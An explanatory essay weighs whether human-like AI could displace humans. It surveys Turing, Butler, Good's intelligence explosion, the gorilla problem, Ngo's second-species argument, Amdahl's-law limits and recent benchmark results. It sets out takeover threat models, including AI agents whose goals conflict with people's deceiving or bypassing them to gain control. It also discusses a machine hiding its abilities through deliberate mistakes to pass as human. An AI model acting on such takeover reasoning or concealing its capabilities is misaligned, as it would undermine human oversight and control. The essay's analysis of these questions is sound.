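# AI that mimics human thinking and the threat to human dominance

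## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do what people need thought to do, such as answering questions, playing chess or writing software. One old fear is that such machines could end human dominance. On this view, humans came to run the planet because they could out-think other animals, many of which are stronger and faster. They would lose that advantage if engineers built machines that think as humans do, and perhaps faster. An early fictional version of this fear is Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which manufactured workers eventually revolt. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of American adults feared that AI could threaten civilization.

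In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) treated this fear as an objection he called "Heads in the Sand". He wrote that people would most like a proof that Man is necessarily superior, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". He thought the objection too weak to need refuting and recommended consolation instead. He also observed that the fear is strongest among intellectual people, because they prize thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. His observation concerns their psychology and leaves open whether thinking put humans in command.

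### Four claims in one

The fear bundles together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. AI reproduces human thinking.
2. Human thinking is what made humans dominant.
3. A machine that has it could therefore take their place.
4. This would happen against human wishes, or without humans noticing.

Psychologists can test whether AI reproduces human thinking by giving people and machines the same tasks, but explaining why humans came to dominate requires evidence from evolutionary history. Individual reasoning is one possible explanation. Others are speech, hands, and the habit of cooperating in large groups and passing on what earlier generations learned. If cooperation explains most of human dominance, a machine that copies one clever person would lack the main source of that dominance, although a million copies of the machine might cooperate well.

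To take humans' place, an AI system would need both the ability and access to money, machinery or people willing to act on its output. Something would also have to make it use them for that purpose. Whether the change goes against human wishes depends on what people would have chosen, since they might knowingly hand over many decisions and be content with the result.

The weak word in the list is "therefore", because a machine could displace humans without thinking like them. Turing remarked that nobody should penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, and the aeroplane wins that race without running. Proof that AI thinks in an alien way would therefore refute the claim that it reproduces human thinking, but would leave the danger about the same. And a perfect copy of human thinking would not threaten anyone's position if it were isolated and ignored.

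### What humans would lose

Human dominance, in the sense that people most fear losing, means that humans have more say than any other agent over what happens to themselves and the planet. People also use the term for two lesser things. One is the authority to make institutional decisions, such as granting a loan, passing a sentence or ordering a military strike. The other is humans' status as the best reasoners.

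Chess shows that humans can lose their place as the best reasoners at a task without losing control. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) note in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* that specialised programs now match or beat human experts at chess and Go. Humans are no longer the best reasoners at the board, but this has not reduced their control over the planet's future. They still write the rules, run the tournaments, throw out players who consult a program, and can switch the program off.

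Chess is a narrow skill, but AI systems are becoming more general. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Yet humans could lose the intellectual contest altogether and still keep their power. Suppose a system answered every question better than any person, but only when asked, and its users were free to ignore it. Humans would stay in power as long as they really weighed its answers before acting on them. People can also give up authority to a system that reasons worse than they do. A bank gives up some when it lets a scoring program cruder than its clerks refuse loans with no appeal.

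### One sum, three kinds of resemblance

"Thinks like a human" is as loose as "dominant". It can mean any of the following:

- *Output resemblance*: an AI gives the answers or makes the choices that people would.
- *Process resemblance*: an AI shows the human pattern of steps, effort and errors on the way to an answer.
- *Mechanism resemblance*: the internal computation that produces an AI's answer is like the one in a human brain.

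To add 36 and 59 with a pencil, a person adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 95. Carrying takes some effort, and a tired person sometimes forgets the 1 and writes 85. A pocket calculator also gives 95, so its output matches the person's. Its process differs, because carrying doesn't noticeably slow it down and it never omits the 1. No one thinks its fixed circuit of logic gates works like a brain, either.

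A large language model, which is a neural network that developers train to predict text, also prints 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the pencil method, including the carried 1. This description is more output, but it looks like evidence about process and even mechanism, which makes the three kinds of resemblance hard to keep apart. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that researchers looked inside one of the company's models and found two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, instead of the carried 1 in the model's own account. To establish process resemblance for addition, a researcher would have to check whether the model makes more errors on sums with a carry, as people do.

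In practice, too, AI can match people's results through a different process. Rmus and colleagues gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents, AI systems that take actions with tools, built on three leading models of 2025. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to distinguish human runs from machine runs. On those 13 tasks, a classifier using only the scores did little better than guessing (0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With features of how each run unfolded, such as the order of clicks or the reaction to a loss, it reached 0.88.

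Three of the four researchers work at Proof of Human, a company whose name suggests it has a stake in the answer. The agents also worked from screenshots, and a software layer turned their replies into clicks, so some of the difference may come from that setup rather than from anything like thinking. Still, equal scores clearly did not mean equal behaviour.

Whether AI mimics the mechanism of human thinking depends on the procedure it follows, not the material it runs on. Turing pointed out that the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer to run on purely mechanical parts, so the fact that brains and modern computers both use electricity is a superficial likeness. He advised looking for "mathematical analogies of function". The neuroscientist David Marr later distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries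 out the procedure. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, engineers understand the chips and basic arithmetic of a language model very well. They mostly cannot work out the procedure that its billions of automatically tuned numbers add up to, which is where a likeness to the brain would have to appear.

### Why training on human text produces resemblance

Training begins with a mass of text, mostly from the internet, which software chops into tokens: words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the average of

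−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the earlier ones. Since people wrote most of the text, the model scores well by continuing it as people would. That is a strong push towards output resemblance. But the formula has no term for how the writers arrived at their words, and finished text leaves out most of the hesitation and crossing-out that went into it.

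Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. They use examples of instructions and suitable responses, so that the model answers a question instead of merely continuing it. Human raters judge the model's outputs, and another round of training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. This moves the model away from how people talk and towards what they like to receive, so its responses are typically more patient and better spelled than most people's.

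Developers train some models further to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These are called reasoning models. A common method is to give the model problems whose answers a program can check, and to reinforce whatever writing led to a correct answer. The steps tend to look human at first because the model learned to write from human text. But the training rewards correct answers, so it can also reinforce steps that no person would take.

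In the addition example, the model can learn to explain carrying a 1 because human text is full of such explanations. But that text contains no instructions for adding two numbers inside a neural network in a single pass. Anthropic suggests that this may be why the model explains addition as a person would but calculates by a method of its own. Training on human data makes human-like answers likely, but the model can produce them by whatever method training happened to find.

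### The imitation game

Turing proposed his test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

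Turing's imitation game judges a machine only by its typed answers. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721, and a person could make the same error by forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, since accurate arithmetic would give it away. Slowness and mistakes would normally count as signs that a machine's thought process resembles a person's, but they can be deliberate imitation.

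Turing also saw that a machine could fail the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

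Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and had them chat on a split screen with a person and an AI at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to pick the human. An AI won if the interrogator chose it over the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which were typically about eight messages long. They ran the two main models with and without a persona prompt, which told the model to write as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

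| AI system | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A later round used fifteen-minute chats and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The result was similar, with interrogators picking GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

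Much of GPT-4.5's success depended on the persona in its prompt. Without the persona, the prompt still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator, but the model did not do better than ELIZA by a statistically significant margin. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions and that developers could train a model to adopt the persona. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine can pass, but a weaker defence of the idea that the model grasps what being human looks like. Bergen makes a similar distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he grants that the models can pass for people but is less sure that they can work out for themselves how to do it. The human players were not coached in how to seem human.

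Turing's limit, that interrogators be right no more than 70% of the time, is easier to meet than the 50% pass mark that Jones and Bergen use. GPT-4.5 without the persona fooled interrogators 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, which is within Turing's limit. Interrogators were right about ELIZA 77% of the time, so it missed the limit by seven points.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine could seem more human than humans because interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of a person and of an AI. A well-chosen persona can fit their idea of a person better than a real stranger does. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of their more reliable reasons for judging a partner human was that the partner didn't know something. A model therefore does better by hiding what it can do, so the game is a poor measure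 of capability and doesn't measure power.

The result is still indirectly relevant to power. Jones and Bergen warn that "counterfeit people" could replace real company and sway opinions. That influence would belong to whoever controls the systems, and for now humans control them.

### Where people part ways

Some people expect machines that match or exceed human reasoning to displace humans as the ones who decide outcomes. They often cite the gorilla problem, which is that humans might come to depend on machines as gorillas now depend on humans. Sceptics answer that imitating human thought does not give a machine a drive to rule, and that it remains a tool of the people who run it. Others think humans could lose influence without anyone seizing power, as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. They call this gradual disempowerment.

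Experiments can test part of this dispute: whether AI behaves and reasons as people do outside a five-minute chat, whether the processes behind its human-like answers are also human-like, and what happens to people's own judgement once they rely on it. The two sides also disagree about whether resembling humans makes AI safer or more dangerous. A machine that thinks as we do might be easier to understand and correct, or it might have picked up the human desire to get one's way.

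## The case that human-like machines would displace humans

The argument for displacement is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, asked in a letter to the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, what creature would succeed humans as rulers of the earth. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he concluded that people were already building it. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to watches and steam engines. He argued that machines evolve much as animals do through natural selection, because people keep and improve the ones that serve them best. Engineers were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race".

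Butler imagined machines free of jealousy, ambition and guilt, so they did not think like people. Humans would become to them what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live well, because machines could not reproduce without human help. He called for the destruction of every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, and its only evidence is a trend that Butler assumed would continue. But he did recognize that humans were safe while machines still needed people to build them.

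Turing took up the idea in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society, a discussion group in Manchester. A year earlier he had offered only consolation to people who feared for their "commanding position", but now he gave them reasons to worry. He argued that engineers could build machines that simulate the human mind very closely. He expected such machines to surpass human abilities before long, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter.

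The statistician I. J. Good added the step that made the argument famous. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, Butler's safeguard would fail, because machines would no longer need people to design their successors.

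Good wanted the explosion to happen. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention humans need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this remark usually leave out the condition. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival". Good still expected the explosion, but he now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

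In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed human dominance to the evolution of cleverer brains and warned that a machine with greater general intelligence could leave humans in the position gorillas are in now. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

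Gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people choose what machines to build. Bostrom says this first move is the one advantage humans have. The gorilla comparison therefore shows what it is like to be the weaker species, but not how likely that is to happen to humans.

### The premises

The most careful modern version comes from Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument, because humans might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Combined with Bostrom's point about evolution, it runs:

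1. Humans control the world more than any other species does because they are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Those systems will be agents that act on their own in pursuit of large-scale goals.
4. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
5. Greater intelligence will let them prevail in that conflict.

*Conclusion*: unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that AI systems will gain control of humanity's future.

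Ngo is most confident that people will build systems more intelligent than themselves, and next most confident that such systems would gain control if they had large-scale goals that conflicted with human ones. He is less sure that the goals would conflict, and least sure that the systems would pursue large-scale goals at all. On that last point, he worries that he may have relied too much on analogies with people. The conclusion needs every step, so modest doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the last four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That would still be an alarming probability for such an event, which is why Ngo separates how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously people should take it.

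The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the comparison with a second species but calls it "very far from airtight logic". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes him in its summary, *Second species argument for AI x-risk*.

Machines could displace humans without thinking like them, so human-like thinking matters to the argument only as a way to build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good believed that designers would have to understand the brain better before they could build one, and he expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He guessed that man would build it "in his own image". Other machines would build the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles those would use, so on his account human-like thinking might last for only one generation of machines.

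The conclusion also treats humans as one side in a conflict, although some people could use intelligent machines against the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI. Humans would remain dominant after a human takeover, but most people would no longer have a say in how they were governed.

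### How human-level machines could outmatch people

Premise 2 requires machines much more intelligent than humans, but a machine that only matched a capable person might be enough. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden thought nobody would bother to build one, since people can already make human brains "by the usual method". According to Barrat, Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Good called this only "fairly probable", and nobody has shown why the cost should be double. A better reply to Bowden is that software has advantages over a person even when it is no more intelligent.

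Every new surgeon needs well over a decade of training, but a developer who has trained one AI model can run a second copy, with all the same skills, by loading the same file of numbers onto more chips. Faster chips, or more of them, can also speed up each copy, within limits. Copies don't need sleep, and their experience isn't lost to retirement.

Copies could also share what they learn, although this is harder than it sounds. *Limits to Learning* notes that biological brains learn continually, whereas artificial neural networks usually learn and are used in separate phases. When one copy of today's typical model solves a problem, the others don't gain the solution unless that copy records it where they can find it or the developer trains the model on it. After that training, every new copy starts with the solution, which people would each have to learn separately.

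Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model under these assumptions:

- each copy reasons exactly as well as one competent researcher;
- each copy works ten times as fast as that researcher;
- each copy runs for all 8,760 hours of the year, while the researcher works 2,000.

In a year, 10,000 copies running nonstop at ten times human speed do the equivalent of 876 million hours of human work (10,000 × 10 × 8,760). That is the output of 438,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Each copy does 87,600 of those hours, or almost 44 working years, which is about a whole career. Having more copies helps with work that can be divided up, while speed helps with work that has to happen in order, such as a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

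The arithmetic treats an hour of reasoning as an hour of results, and most of what people want done isn't like that. Imagine a twelve-month biology project in which the researcher spends six months thinking and six months waiting for cells to grow. A copy that does nearly 44 years of thinking in a year finishes the thinking in about four days. The cells still take six months. Computer scientists use a general formula for this, called Amdahl's law:

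speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the share of the original time that goes on the part being accelerated, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With f = 0.5 and s = 43.8, the whole project goes just under twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. The company could run thousands of such projects side by side, but then it would need thousands of laboratories and the materials to stock them. It might also save time by choosing its experiments better, so that it needs fewer of them.

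Coordination would also take time. People in large groups spend much of their time finding out what the others are doing, and 10,000 copies would have to do some of this too. They might do it better than people because they have no careers to protect from one another. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so if one copy misreads a result, having the others check it may not help much.

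The copies would also need permission to act. A regulator must approve a drug trial, a landowner must agree to sell a site for a factory, and a bank must process the payment. On these assumptions alone, the 438,000 imaginary researchers are very capable but have no power. To gain it, they would have to persuade, pay, deceive or bypass people. The amount of thinking they can do could help with any of these, but the example doesn't show how much it would help.

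### Whether reasoning put humans in charge

The argument assumes that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. AI Impacts lists several objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that they dominate moths in any sense. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people. Humans may instead owe their position to their ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artefacts.

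The calculator objection fails against a machine with broad abilities. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. This hasn't protected them from people, so a species can be worse at one mental ability and still dominate. Russell's example doesn't show which abilities matter for dominance, and scientists who study human evolution disagree about that.

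The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a central part in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), a term he took from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, shells and speed, which evolve over many generations. Humans can work out a way round a defence within their own lifetimes, too quickly for other species to evolve a response. They reason about cause and effect, then set a trap, cook out the poison or drive the herd into an ambush. Pinker argues that reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, because know-how is worth more to people who can exchange it. His account gives the first premise some of its best support, although he is also among the best-known sceptics about an AI takeover.

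Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). They accept that people are cleverer than other animals, but argue that no individual is nearly clever enough to work out how to live in even one difficult habitat. People survive by copying methods that earlier generations gradually improved, often without knowing why the methods work. Their best example is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of the 1840s, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island, where the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived for centuries. Franklin's men were intelligent and well equipped, and had plenty of reason to think hard about finding food, but they all died. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island about sixty years later, he learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and his crew lived.

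Franklin's fate shows that reasoning can't replace inherited know-how at short notice. Reasoning still matters, though, since people had to invent and improve the snow house and the seal harpoon, and Amundsen had to understand enough of what he saw to copy it.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked for the difference in children too young for schooling to have had much effect. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated and using a person's gestures to find a reward.

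On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time, and the apes only 33% to 36%. If humans had a general advantage in intelligence from the start, the children should have led on both sets of tasks. They led clearly only on the social tasks, where they had to learn from or communicate with someone else.

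This result fits the cultural account well, but two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence. The experimenters were human, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes from another, as the primatologist Christophe Boesch objected. The children were also toddlers, far from their adult abilities. Human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the test can't show how much of that later growth comes from the brain maturing and how much from teaching.

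In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding uses the cultural account against the gorilla problem, arguing that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is deceptive. A human who grew up without any culture would control very little, so the difference between individual brains can't by itself explain the huge gap in power between the species. On his view, a modest difference in ability let humans begin to accumulate culture, and the accumulated culture then produced the gap. A machine somewhat cleverer than a person would not get the same leap, because humans have already made it. It would also face a civilisation of billions of people with their tools, including other AI systems, rather than one unaided human brain.

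Part of this objection has a good answer. Unlike Franklin's men on the ice, a language model starts out with training on much of what humans have written down. It can also pass on what it finds by writing programs, instructions and training data for later models to use. Ngo expects replication, cultural learning and repeated improvement among many AI systems to matter during the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If culture made humans dominant, machines that can learn from accumulated knowledge and add to it have the relevant kind of ability.

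The chimpanzee comparison remains weakened despite this reply. Chimpanzees can't read human books, but humans would keep their own libraries and could read much of what AI systems wrote. Text also leaves out a lot of practical knowledge, such as how a well-sewn seam in a sealskin should feel. The machines would enter a culture that humans already run, so humans would start from a much better position than any gorilla has had. How long that advantage lasted would depend on how fast AI systems added to human knowledge. If they added to it faster than people could read the additions, having the libraries would help humans less each year.

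So the first premise survives in an altered form: humans are dominant because they reason, learn from one another and cooperate in large numbers.

### How far AI already does AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends mainly on a machine's ability to design better machines. In an earlier essay for *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), he imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for slightly more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. There would then be "an explosive development in science".

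There is a gap in this reasoning, which a little arithmetic makes visible. Suppose the first machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before. The design times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. However many generations follow, they all fit within 24 months, and progress races ahead until it hits a physical limit. In general, if the first design takes time T and each later one takes k times as long as the last, the total is

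T + kT + k²T + … = T / (1 − k),

provided that k is below 1. If k equals 1, a new machine arrives every twelve months for ever. If k is above 1, because every improvement is harder to find than the last, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Good gave a reason to expect machines to design machines. He gave no reason why k should be below 1, so the explosion he thought would "unquestionably" follow is really a bet about how quickly research problems get harder.

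The loop can also run without anything like a second species. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Developers could use many specialised systems, each doing one part of the job under human direction, instead of AGI agents that transform themselves. On Drexler's account, premise 2 could come true quickly while premise 3, about agents with large-scale goals, stayed false.

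The most direct figures on how far this has gone come from Anthropic, a laboratory that sells AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which could inflate the result if they overrate Claude's share, and outsiders have no easy way to check.

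Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Amdahl's law explains how this can be consistent with such a steep rise. If Claude's 26% of the work once took 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly, the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to take over at least half of the work. The real limit may be higher, because people also use AI in the work they lead, or lower, because Claude isn't instant and somebody has to check what it produces. Experiments on large models also need chips and days or weeks of running time, however quickly someone designs them.

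The increase from below 1% to 26% therefore measures a change in who does the work, while Good's argument depends on a change in how fast the work gets done. Anthropic's two findings together are consistent with the stage before an intelligence explosion, but also with people continuing to do the hard parts of research.

More than 20 researchers wrote in a paper, which the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on in September 2026, that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Such extrapolations assume that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. Pachocki and Clark know their laboratories' unpublished work, but their employers benefit when investors believe that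 such systems are close. Hinton and Bengio have spent years warning about AI and do not have the same reason to exaggerate.

In software, a system that could carry out months-long research projects would come close to meeting Good's condition. People would still make its chips, build its data centres and supply its electricity, so part of Butler's safeguard would remain as long as those jobs needed people.

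## The case that imitation leaves humans in charge

People who doubt that AI will displace humans tend to give one of two reasons, and often switch between them. Some say that language models copy the form of human reasoning without understanding anything. Others say that a machine could reason superbly and still have no power, because people would decide where to use it and when to switch it off. Either claim could be true without the other. For instance, a bank's crude scoring program can refuse a loan without understanding anything.

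### Reasoning as a style of writing

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make the case for shallow imitation. (LLM is short for large language model.) They concentrate on abduction, which means inferring from an observation what probably caused it. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it rained. That is only a guess, since somebody may have run a sprinkler, so a good reasoner compares the two explanations. Bayes' theorem gives a way to do it:

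P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h),

where h is an explanation, e is the evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose there was a 10% chance of rain that day and a 30% chance that the sprinkler ran. Rain would certainly wet the lawn, and the sprinkler would do so 80% of the time. Rain scores 0.10 and the sprinkler 0.24, so the sprinkler is more than twice as likely.

A language model calculates probabilities for words, not for whether rain or a sprinkler wet the grass. According to Floridi and colleagues, it gives rain as the cause because people often do so when they write about wet grass. It also reproduces the form of an explanation, including the "because" and the conclusion. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention the battery and the thickened oil, then settle on the battery as a mechanic would, but without having checked the car. Models also tend to offer an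 explanation when a careful person would ask for more information, a habit that Floridi and colleagues suggest calling "over-abduction".

The argument's weak point is the step from "it predicts words" to "it doesn't reason". If a user asks why the grass is wet and mentions that it hasn't rained for a month, the most likely continuation is that the sprinkler was on. To predict such text well, a model has to respond to the same facts as a person using Bayes' theorem. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes: treating fluent performance as proof of a human-like mind, and treating next-word prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning at all. Floridi and colleagues themselves accept that models learn enough about cause and effect from text to answer many causal questions.

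They also argue that when a model beats people, its training may have included many similar problems, and that it may fail when a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist. Researchers can test this explanation, unlike the claim about understanding.

The computational linguist Shalom Lappin takes a milder view in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), concluding that language models are "neither stochastic parrots nor agents of general intelligence". He thinks they recognise patterns very well but generalise poorly to unfamiliar kinds of reasoning. His evidence includes an experiment that gave versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 three classic planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Their accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew, and a crude rule that always takes the best-looking next step did at least as well as most of them. But the experimenters didn't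 test any people, and both models date from 2024.

Lappin reviews another case in which a verdict like this changed quickly. In 2022 researchers reported that language models did worse than chance at matching verbs to subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that people in such experiments had received instructions and the models had not. When he gave two models a couple of example sentences first, the smaller did at least as well as people and the larger beat them on almost every kind of sentence, so the earlier failure had come largely from how the researchers ran the test.

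### A neural network made of goats

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, thinks his colleagues are too quick to see human traits in language models. To make the point in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), he built a neural network inside a medieval strategy game from 1999.

He used the game's map editor to make a NAND gate in which goats carry the signal. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. The gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build any digital circuit from enough NAND gates. With similar gates he made a perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, which compares each of two inputs with a stored weight and outputs 1 only if both match. His project page, *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, shows the perceptron working and reports that its training circuit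 worked in a test outside the game, but that he was still scripting the in-game version.

In principle, the goats could run a whole language model on a large enough map. They would produce the same replies as the chatbot, but few people would think the herd had empathy. So the impression of a mind depends partly on how a computation looks to the observer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

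De Wynter wants researchers to start by assuming that there is nothing unique about a language model, and to say how they will measure a trait before they look for it. He doesn't claim that models lack understanding, and his goat example couldn't prove it. If a computer could simulate a human brain, so could the goats, and nobody would conclude from this that people understand nothing. Someone who believes that a mind requires only the right computation can accept that the herd would have a mind.

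A chatbot that ran on the goats would take so long to write a word that it would threaten nobody, no matter what it understood.

De Wynter also surveyed more than 300 recent papers, according to Windows Central's *I read this Age of Empires II essay on human attributes*. IBM (2026) reported that 57% of the papers in his survey assumed models have human-like traits before any experiment. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that models have them. The 57% is probably too high, because his rules counted a paper as assuming that models show empathy even if it only examined whether they do. The 77% might reflect bias, but it might also reflect generous definitions of the traits, or that researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

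### Tests with unfamiliar problems

If models mostly repeat patterns from their training, they should do badly on problems unlike any they were trained on. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a test designed to check this. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.5%, which looked like strong support for the sceptics.

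It didn't last. In July the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 30.2%. In September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

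FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, followed a similar course. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test too easy to remain useful. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected the questions after errors turned up in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Bad questions could explain some of the low early scores, but they could hardly account for such a large rise.

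These results count heavily against the prediction that models fail on unfamiliar problems, but they don't prove that the models understand anything. A defender of the shallow-imitation argument could say that Astra recombines known techniques, although mathematicians often do that too. The defender could also credit the software around the model. Floridi and colleagues wrote that a model which needs a separate reasoning engine would only confirm their point. That might be true of language models, but someone worried about displacement has no reason to care which part of the system does the reasoning.

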